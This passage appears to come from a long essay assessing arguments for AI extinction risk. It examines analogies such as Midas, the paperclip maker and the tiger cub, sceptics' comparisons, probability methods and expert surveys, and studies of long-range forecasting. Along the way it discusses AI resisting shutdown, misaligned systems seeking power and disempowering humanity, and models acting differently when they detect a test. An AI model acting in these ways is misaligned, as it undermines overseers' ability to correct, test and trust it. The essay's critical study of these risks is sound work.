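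The Midas legend explains well what a badly chosen objective is, but it isn't evidence of how machines behave. It helps answer the common objection that a really intelligent machine would know what we meant. Dionysus presumably knew that Midas would want dinner, but he granted the wish as stated. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about AI, which might recognise what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it.

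The Midas comparison fails at the end of the story, when Midas begs Dionysus to take back the gift and the god tells him how to wash it away, by bathing in the river Pactolus. The loss would have been permanent only if the god had refused. Hinton's claim that an AI would resist being switched off is an attempt to show why a loss from AI might be permanent, but the legend doesn't support that claim.

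The paperclip maker is a thought experiment rather than an analogy because it isn't based on a familiar case. Bostrom published it in 2003. In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Jones's retelling at Gresham College, this wipes out humanity.

Bostrom stipulates that the machine's only goal is to get ever more of one thing, and that nobody can stop it. Given those assumptions, the disaster follows almost automatically. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, because nothing in the description is contradictory.

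An obvious solution is to ask for a million paperclips and no more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers that the machine could never be quite certain it had made a million. Even if it were 99.9999 per cent sure, it could raise that figure slightly by counting again or building better counting equipment, and it has no other use for the world's resources. The answer is ingenious, but it works only because the machine has no other goal, since a slight preference for saving electricity would make it stop.

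The paperclip story gives no reason to expect anyone to build such a machine. Today's developers train their systems on a very wide range of writing and tasks, and the resulting systems don't look much like a single-minded paperclip maker. A speaker who wants to show that real AI might behave this way needs the evidence about agents that go beyond their instructions.

### The tiger cub, and the mother and baby

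Hinton's tiger cub analogy is best known from his public lectures. In Hobart he considered keeping the cub drugged instead of getting rid of it, but thought this unreliable.

Comparing AI to a tiger cub is a fair way to warn that something may be harmless only because it is still weak. But people know what tiger cubs become because they have seen tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. The comparison suggests danger because the chosen animal is a tiger, and the same reasoning about a puppy would lead us to expect a loyal companion.

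Bostrom's fable of the sparrows has the same weakness. In the version Gleiser (2014) also recounts, sparrows tired of building nests decide to find an owl to do the work. A few of them want to learn how to tame owls before anyone brings one home. That order is sensible, and it supports the action step. But the story includes the conflict from the start, because owls eat sparrows.

Hinton's comparison with a mother and baby is meant to show how people could stay safe from a more intelligent AI. He says a baby can control its more intelligent mother because evolution made its crying unbearable to her and gave her hormonal rewards for looking after it. If he is right, the baby's control depends on the mother's concern, and an AI would not have that concern unless developers found a way to put it there. The comparison therefore describes what successful alignment might look like but not how to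 achieve it.

"Control" also overstates the influence a baby has. A baby can get itself fed, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Babies grow up and take over their own lives, whereas humanity would presumably remain dependent. The Stellar Moments summary of the Hobart lecture describes the proposal as ceding control to something that cares about us. Some people would welcome such a future, but others would call it disempowerment, even if humanity were well cared for.

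Rendall and colleagues use nearly the same relationship for the opposite purpose, to argue that humans could no more control a determined superintelligence than small children could control an adult. Hinton could agree, because the mother in his analogy isn't trying to thwart her baby. Both comparisons support the view that when one side is far more capable, the outcome depends mainly on what that side wants.

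Jones's example of Clever Hans is a useful warning about all such comparisons. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. We readily see minds like ours where there are none, and comparing AI to a tiger or a mother encourages us to attribute an animal's feelings to software. This is a good reason to distrust the imagery but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines feeling anything.

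### Aliens and the car heading for a cliff

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell had used a similar joke in a 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and two other physicists. Hinton has since taken up the theme in a lecture at Queen's University called "Living with Alien Beings".

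The email supports the action step. If something much more capable than us were certain to arrive within a few decades, it would be foolish to wait until then to prepare. The arrival is certain in the joke, but for AI we have only forecasts that experts dispute. An uninvited visitor is also alarming, but the email contains nothing about what the aliens want.

The most important difference between AI and an alien invasion is that people choose whether to build AI, whereas they would have no say in whether aliens came. That makes AI easier to prevent in principle, but it may also be harder to resist because companies can make money from it.

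Russell compared relying on AI's dangers never to materialise to driving towards a cliff and assuming that "we're bound to run out of gas before we get there", a remark Rendall and colleagues trace to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*. The analogy is a strong reply to people who agree that superintelligence would be dangerous but expect progress to stall. It has no force against people who don't believe superintelligence would be dangerous. A driver also loses almost nothing by braking, whereas we might lose a great deal by giving up advanced AI.

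*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, in The New Yorker, quotes Bostrom's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". This comparison likewise assumes that AI is dangerous. It expresses his view of how unprepared we are, but someone who doubts the danger has no reason to accept the comparison.

### Possible, probable or merely vivid

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he asked whether it would attract lightning too. He didn't treat the likeness as proof, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates analogies that make a claim more probable from those that only show it is worth taking seriously. Other comparisons only help people understand a claim that needs support from elsewhere.

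| Comparison | Step it bears on | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | capability, and part of conflict | makes loss of control worth taking seriously |
| Evolution | conflict | shows that unintended drives are possible |
| Paperclip maker | conflict | shows that high intelligence and a worthless goal are compatible |
| Ants | conflict | explains harm without malice |
| Midas | conflict | explains a badly chosen objective |
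| Tiger cub | capability and action | explains why early harmlessness may not last |
| Mother and baby | action | describes a goal for developers |
| Aliens | action | explains why preparation should start early |
| Cliff | action | answers one excuse for carrying on |

None of these comparisons gives a figure for the probability step. Estimating a probability requires many similar cases and a record of how often they went badly. The gorilla comparison comes closest, because other species have also had to live with humans. But some of those species have done badly and others, such as rats, have done very well, and none of them trained humans the way humans train AI.

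The analogies with gorillas, ants and small children don't strengthen one another as independent analogies would, because all three differ from the case of AI in the same way. In each, the less capable creature had no part in designing the more capable one, whereas humans design AI. Anyone who thinks this difference is decisive can reject all three at once.

### The comparisons sceptics use

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2024 that worrying now about how to control superintelligence was like worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that would cross oceans at close to the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jets safe before they existed, and engineers later made them extremely safe.

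People made flying safer largely by investigating crashes and fixing what had gone wrong. AI can improve in the same way if people survive its failures and can find the causes. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack looks a lot like an inquiry into a plane crash. But some AI models change their behaviour when they detect a test, which aircraft don't do. And an AI failure that killed everyone would leave no one to improve the next design. The comparison supports confidence about AI whose mistakes people can correct, which is not the kind that Soares and Hinton fear most.

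Electricity is the favourite comparison of people who expect AI to change the world gradually. The AI researcher Andrew Ng calls AI "the new electricity", and Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity among their normal technologies. Electricity was dangerous at first and took decades to spread because factories had to reorganise around it. Where AI depends on similar changes, the comparison is a good reason to expect slow adoption. It fails as an argument against conflict between AI and humans because electricity has no goals, so the comparison makes AI look harmless from the start, much as comparing AI to a tiger makes it look dangerous.

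Sceptics also point to past panics over new technologies, most of which predicted disasters that never came. Unlike the other comparisons, this one draws on many cases, so it could in principle support a probability estimate. In a transcript published by openparliament.ca, a speaker asked about this conceded that many of the earlier warnings were wrong, but replied that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real and that we treat them very differently from the internet. What the record implies about AI therefore depends on whether AI is more like the internet or nuclear weapons. The record is also biased on extinction warnings, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

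Jones draws a more hopeful lesson from the bomb, which his lecture lists with kings among earlier overlords. He says we learned the value of treaties and oversight from the nuclear age. But bombs need people to launch them, and kings needed soldiers to obey them. An AI that could act without human help would lack this weakness, which made the earlier overlords manageable. Rendall and colleagues draw a darker lesson, that decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

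Some comparisons are about the sceptics. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, finds parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and lists "AI Risk Denialism" among his keywords. Both kinds of sceptic may reject expert warnings. But we know from measurements that people who deny a well-established scientific finding are wrong, and no one has measured a superintelligence. The comparison might help explain why some people dismiss the risk, but it can't show that they are mistaken.

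Ng also made the best-known joke on the sceptical side. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison challenges the action step, on the grounds that it is pointless to work on a problem so remote that nobody knows what form it will take. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His version fits better now that companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI. But everyone knows that people can't breathe on Mars, so his comparison assumes that superintelligence is dangerous, which is what he and Ng disagree about.

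## Where the probability estimates come from and how far to trust them

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These views are hard to reconcile, because if nobody knows how to estimate the chance, there is no obvious reason to prefer 10 per cent to 1 or 40 per cent.

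Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar things have happened before, by calculating the probability from a reliable model of how the event would come about, or, failing both, by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for AI. They object when governments restrict people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify to the people and companies restricted, such as a company that would have to stop releasing its models openly. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

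### Counting similar cases

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting probability. An insurer could use drivers from the same city or drivers of the same age, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. No past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI, so the choice of reference class can change that estimate much more.

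In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff collected dozens of past frequencies and used them to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years. The table gives his weighted average for each class.

| What AI is compared with | What he counted | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats to humanity | estimates for asteroids, supernovas, bioterrorism and so on | 0.005% |
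| Today's AI systems | serious incidents so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | serious defects, such as those behind recalls of cars and drugs | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | extinctions so far, of which there are none | 3.9% |
| A newly intelligent species | other species that it wiped out | 6.7% |

Someone who thinks of AI as one more alleged doomsday threat starts with a risk estimate over a thousand times lower than someone who thinks of it as a new species. Freitas-Groff's estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes.

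The choices inside a class matter nearly as much. The species class puts a number on the gorilla comparison. Its main evidence is that about half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests 50 per cent. But humans may be unusually destructive. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven living species of great ape have caused no extinctions, so the average for all eight is 50 ÷ 8, or about 6 per cent. Averaging the same evidence over the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent.

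Inventions raise a different difficulty, because no invention has ever caused human extinction and yet zero is not a safe estimate for the next one. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical formula for events that have never happened. After *n* harmless cases, it puts the chance for the next case at

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

The estimated probability is about 6 per cent if there have been seven threatening inventions in the past, and 0.6 per cent if there have been eighty. The estimate can therefore change tenfold depending on whether someone lists "nuclear weapons" as one invention or counts each new type of bomb separately. The starting value of 0.5 is also an assumption, and it has a large effect when there are so few cases.

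Narayanan and Kapoor would take all this as proof of their point that extinct animals and past industrial revolutions reveal nothing about what people are unsure of, which is whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff anticipates a milder complaint, that the two sides will just play "reference-class tennis", each answering the other's comparison with its own favourite. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. That is a good reason to do it, but finding where people disagree doesn't settle the disagreement, and he calls his own work rough and advises against treating it as definitive.

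His figures also depended on which outcome he estimated. When he estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would come to control, rather than the chance that it kills everyone, his figures ran from 5 to 60 per cent. Based on these comparisons, humanity is far more likely to lose a great deal of control than to go extinct. A lecturer who switches between the two outcomes without saying so can multiply the stated risk.

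### Multiplying the steps

Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has seen one. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can then calculate, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it depends only on physical processes. The risk from AI depends on how inventors, companies and governments behave, and no one has a comparable theory of that.

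The best-known substitute is Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
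| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to around 10 per cent.

This method lets a critic see exactly where to disagree. Someone who doubles Carlsmith's probability that alignment is hard, and accepts everything else, ends up at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks people would nearly always stop a misaligned system before the damage spread could change the fifth step from 40 per cent to 4 per cent and get 0.5 per cent. But the result is still not a measurement, because all six inputs are Carlsmith's opinions.

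Long chains can also produce figures that are too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump cleared all six. A candidate who has survived five hurdles is much stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and the effect on the estimate compounds with each step. Six steps at 80 per cent give 26 per cent, but ten give 11 per cent, so anyone can make a story look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

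*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, argues the opposite, that chains of steps make people overestimate the risk. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, using steps close to Carlsmith's but without the 2070 deadline. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent. The essay argues that these averages hide how unsure everyone is, and that if any one step is very unlikely, the whole risk is low.

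Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two steps, each either 90 per cent or 10 per cent likely, and we have no idea which. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives a risk of 25 per cent. But there are four equally likely cases, with true risks of 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent, so the risk is below 10 per cent in three of the four. Applying the same reasoning to the survey answers, the essay reaches a best estimate of 1.6 per cent and concludes that the risk is probably under 3 per cent.

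The reasoning is correct about what is most likely, but it doesn't remove the danger, because the average of 81, 9, 9 and 1 is still 25. A government that cannot tell which case it is in has good reason to plan for the average, just as a family keeps its fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. The essay's better practical conclusion is that finding out which case we are in would be worth a lot of money. If alignment turned out to be easy, for example, most of the risk would go away.

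### Personal judgement

Ord's estimate for AI, one in ten over the next century, has a much simpler basis. He puts the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future at about 20 per cent. He bases the 50 per cent largely on what AI researchers expect. The 20 per cent is his own judgement, and he could not show that someone who said 2 per cent had made a mistake.

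Hinton usually puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. He has said that his private estimate is over 50 per cent, and that he lowers it because people whose opinions he respects are less worried. Giving weight to colleagues' views is sensible when the evidence is thin, but it means that an audience shouldn't treat Hinton's figure as independent of theirs, since he has already adjusted it to take their views into account.

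*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Yampolskiy. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about half but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says over 10 per cent within the next decade.

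Press coverage can misstate even a careful estimate. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate correctly in its body, but its opening summary puts AI wiping out humanity in "this decade", which had only a few years left.

### What thousands of AI researchers think

Lecturers who don't want to rely on one person's judgement often cite surveys. The most quoted series comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, which has run it since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, the survey team asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and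 Soares note that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, but it had collected the answers in December 2024, so they describe opinion before the incidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the median on the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

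Researchers who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and about 10 per cent in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and sending an invitation that mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. The best evidence that activists are not producing the 5 per cent median is that it was the same among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

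But this defence also shows that people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same number as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt that the number reflects expertise. The experts know how to build AI systems, which helps them judge the capability step but is less relevant to whether governments would react in time.

The wording of the question also seems able to double the answers on its own. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions at random. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for the version about catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI, and 5 per cent for the version about catastrophe from AI advances in general. These can't both be right, because the first kind of catastrophe is included in the second and so can't be more likely. No single respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

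The effect is larger for dates. Researchers in the newer survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, and AI Impacts doesn't fully know what explains it.

A respondent who types "5" may also mean something much smaller. Few people have practice with tiny probabilities, and 1 can seem like the lowest possible answer on a percentage scale. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk from AI several orders of magnitude lower when they could answer in odds, such as one in a million, with familiar rare events for comparison. AI researchers are better with numbers than most people, but nobody knows how much a similar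 change would lower their answers.

### What a lecturer can claim from the surveys

A lecturer can fairly say that about half of the AI researchers in a large survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, but not that researchers have found the risk to be 10 per cent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the answers in the December 2024 survey were at or below 1 per cent and another quarter were at or above 25 per cent. He thinks outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts don't agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050, three mathematics professors said 60 to 80 per cent, some respondents called the risk low, and others thought too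 little was known to give a figure.

The result can also depend on which experts are asked. At a 2026 meeting for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but they chose that work because they were worried. Selection is also a problem for a recent set of video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories, several of whom put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers, Palisade Research, found the interviewees through personal contacts and admit that they aren't representative.

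Survey results depend on exactly what the experts were asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so its results are less alarming than they sound beside the AI Impacts result. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

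Agreement is weak evidence if everybody has read the same things. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, far closer together than the human experts'. These estimates don't count as 241 separate confirmations, because the models learned from much the same writing, in which 10 per cent is a common figure. Human experts who go to the same conferences may have the same problem to a smaller degree.

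The most famous appeal to expert authority, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (May 2023), contains no probability estimate. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness, since it makes no claim to measure anything.

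A lecturer can use the signatures to rebut the claim that only cranks and outsiders take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely the signatories thought it was. Someone could have signed whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two. The signatories also didn't say what governments should do, and the surveys don't settle that either. In the newer AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34 per cent said slower.

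### Superforecasters against experts

People trust weather forecasters without understanding their models, because they can check yesterday's forecast. People can judge political forecasters the same way. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still confident it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of this kind, and one might hope they could also judge the risk from AI.

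Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting everyday questions carries over to existential risk. If somebody with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land next year, we wouldn't start preparing. They also think that a record on everyday questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. On nearly all questions the two are equally good. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which of them was better. Their calculation has the two forecast different events, which makes the test harder than necessary. If both forecast the same events, a rough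 calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts might be enough, but no human forecaster makes that many either.

The most careful attempt to collect forecasts of extinction was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on particular dangers. They worked for months, first alone, then in teams, and finally in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers paid them for good arguments as well as good forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

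The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Both groups were estimating extinction alone, which is one reason their figures are lower than those in the surveys.

Months of paid argument hardly brought the groups closer, which suggests that their disagreement did not come only from starting with different information. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the organisers' report. In a follow-up study, the institute traced much of the disagreement to general views of how the world works that have little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training in forecasting could not make a difference because there was too little evidence to work from.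 They read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold.

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 per cent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

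Superforecasters therefore deserve less deference about the speed of AI than their reputation suggests. Their extinction estimate was not necessarily too low, because a person can misjudge AI's progress on mathematics problems and still be right that humanity would survive advanced AI. The institute found no clear connection in the tournament between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and the size of their extinction estimates.

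The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI from experts and the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, compared with the public's median of 10 per cent. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The tournament's experts underestimated AI, so the panel may be too cautious as well, but the company heads have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress.

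### If the estimates are unreliable, is the danger small?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published figures are more likely to be too high than too low. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Also, under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an unlimited penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They grant in a footnote that there may also be reasons the figures are too low, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

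That is a defensible rule for governments, but it isn't a reason to believe the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepts this but asks that the policies also do some good if the risk is high, which seems fair.

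AI Impacts makes a related defence of its surveys, though it agrees that the researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. People used to say that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, but the surveys show that it is false. Even if a guess of 10 per cent from someone who builds these systems is poor evidence that the true figure is 10 per cent, it can still be good evidence against treating the risk as zero. AI Impacts adds that every policy, including doing nothing, depends on a guess about the future, so the only choice is whether to state the guess.

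People who run forecasting projects give a further reason to state the risk as a number. Words like "negligible" and "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and forecasts that use them are hard to prove wrong. Numbers also make a change of mind visible. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10 per cent, and then AI helps somebody shut down a national power grid for a day. If the first person moves to one in a thousand and the second hardly moves, they learn that only the second had expected such an attack. Numbers aren't always clearer than words, though. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, which puzzled people who would have called that terrifying.

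Better forecasting wouldn't solve the problem that the chance of catastrophe depends on what people do about it. Astronomers can calculate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce that risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

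A low estimate may already assume government action, since some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to ban or restrain dangerous AI, as a commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out. If a forecaster says 2 per cent for that reason, and a minister then decides that 2 per cent is too low to act on, the forecast no longer applies.

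## Whether anyone can predict effects on the far future

Lectures tend to treat two different forecasts as one. The first is about this century, such as a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The second is that reducing this risk would benefit trillions of people over millions of years, which is a claim about how an act today will affect the world centuries from now. Someone could be right about the danger this century and have no idea how any particular policy would affect the year 3000.

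### Forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to make forecasts up to 25 years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate those forecasts had proved by 2022. In Tetlock's earlier work, which covered forecasts of up to five years, experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell as the events got further away.

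For the longer test he chose things that change slowly. Forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The error on each forecast is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 70 per cent to an event that happened has an error of (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Answering 50 per cent to everything gives 0.25. The table shows average errors, so lower is better. The "average rate" rows show what a forecaster would have scored by giving every candidate the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

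| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts about nuclear proliferation and border changes became less accurate over longer periods, but they kep some accuracy. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to the candidates that didn't. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists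 had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and errors there grew about two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to these errors and extended them. After just over 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 per cent to every question, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be better than that after 100. Beating 50 per cent is easy here, because nearly all the candidates stayed as they were, so a person who answered "no" every time would also do it.

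The study is small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers acknowledge that they picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The study shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible, but it doesn't show that people can do it for a new technology.

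The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists said 11 per cent on average and the others 18 per cent. For the next 100 years they said 40 and 42 per cent, which are so close that knowing which group had the better record doesn't help us choose between them. The absence of a nuclear attack since 1997 doesn't settle who was right about the first 25 years either. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without an attack would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent.

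### Why there is so little other evidence

People have long made forecasts about the distant future, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the old forecasts very hard to learn from. He studied them for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts of ten years or more.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 a group of forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasters that year expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer or a program that does well only on IQ tests might count. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Somebody predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two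 sources researchers later found disagreed, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

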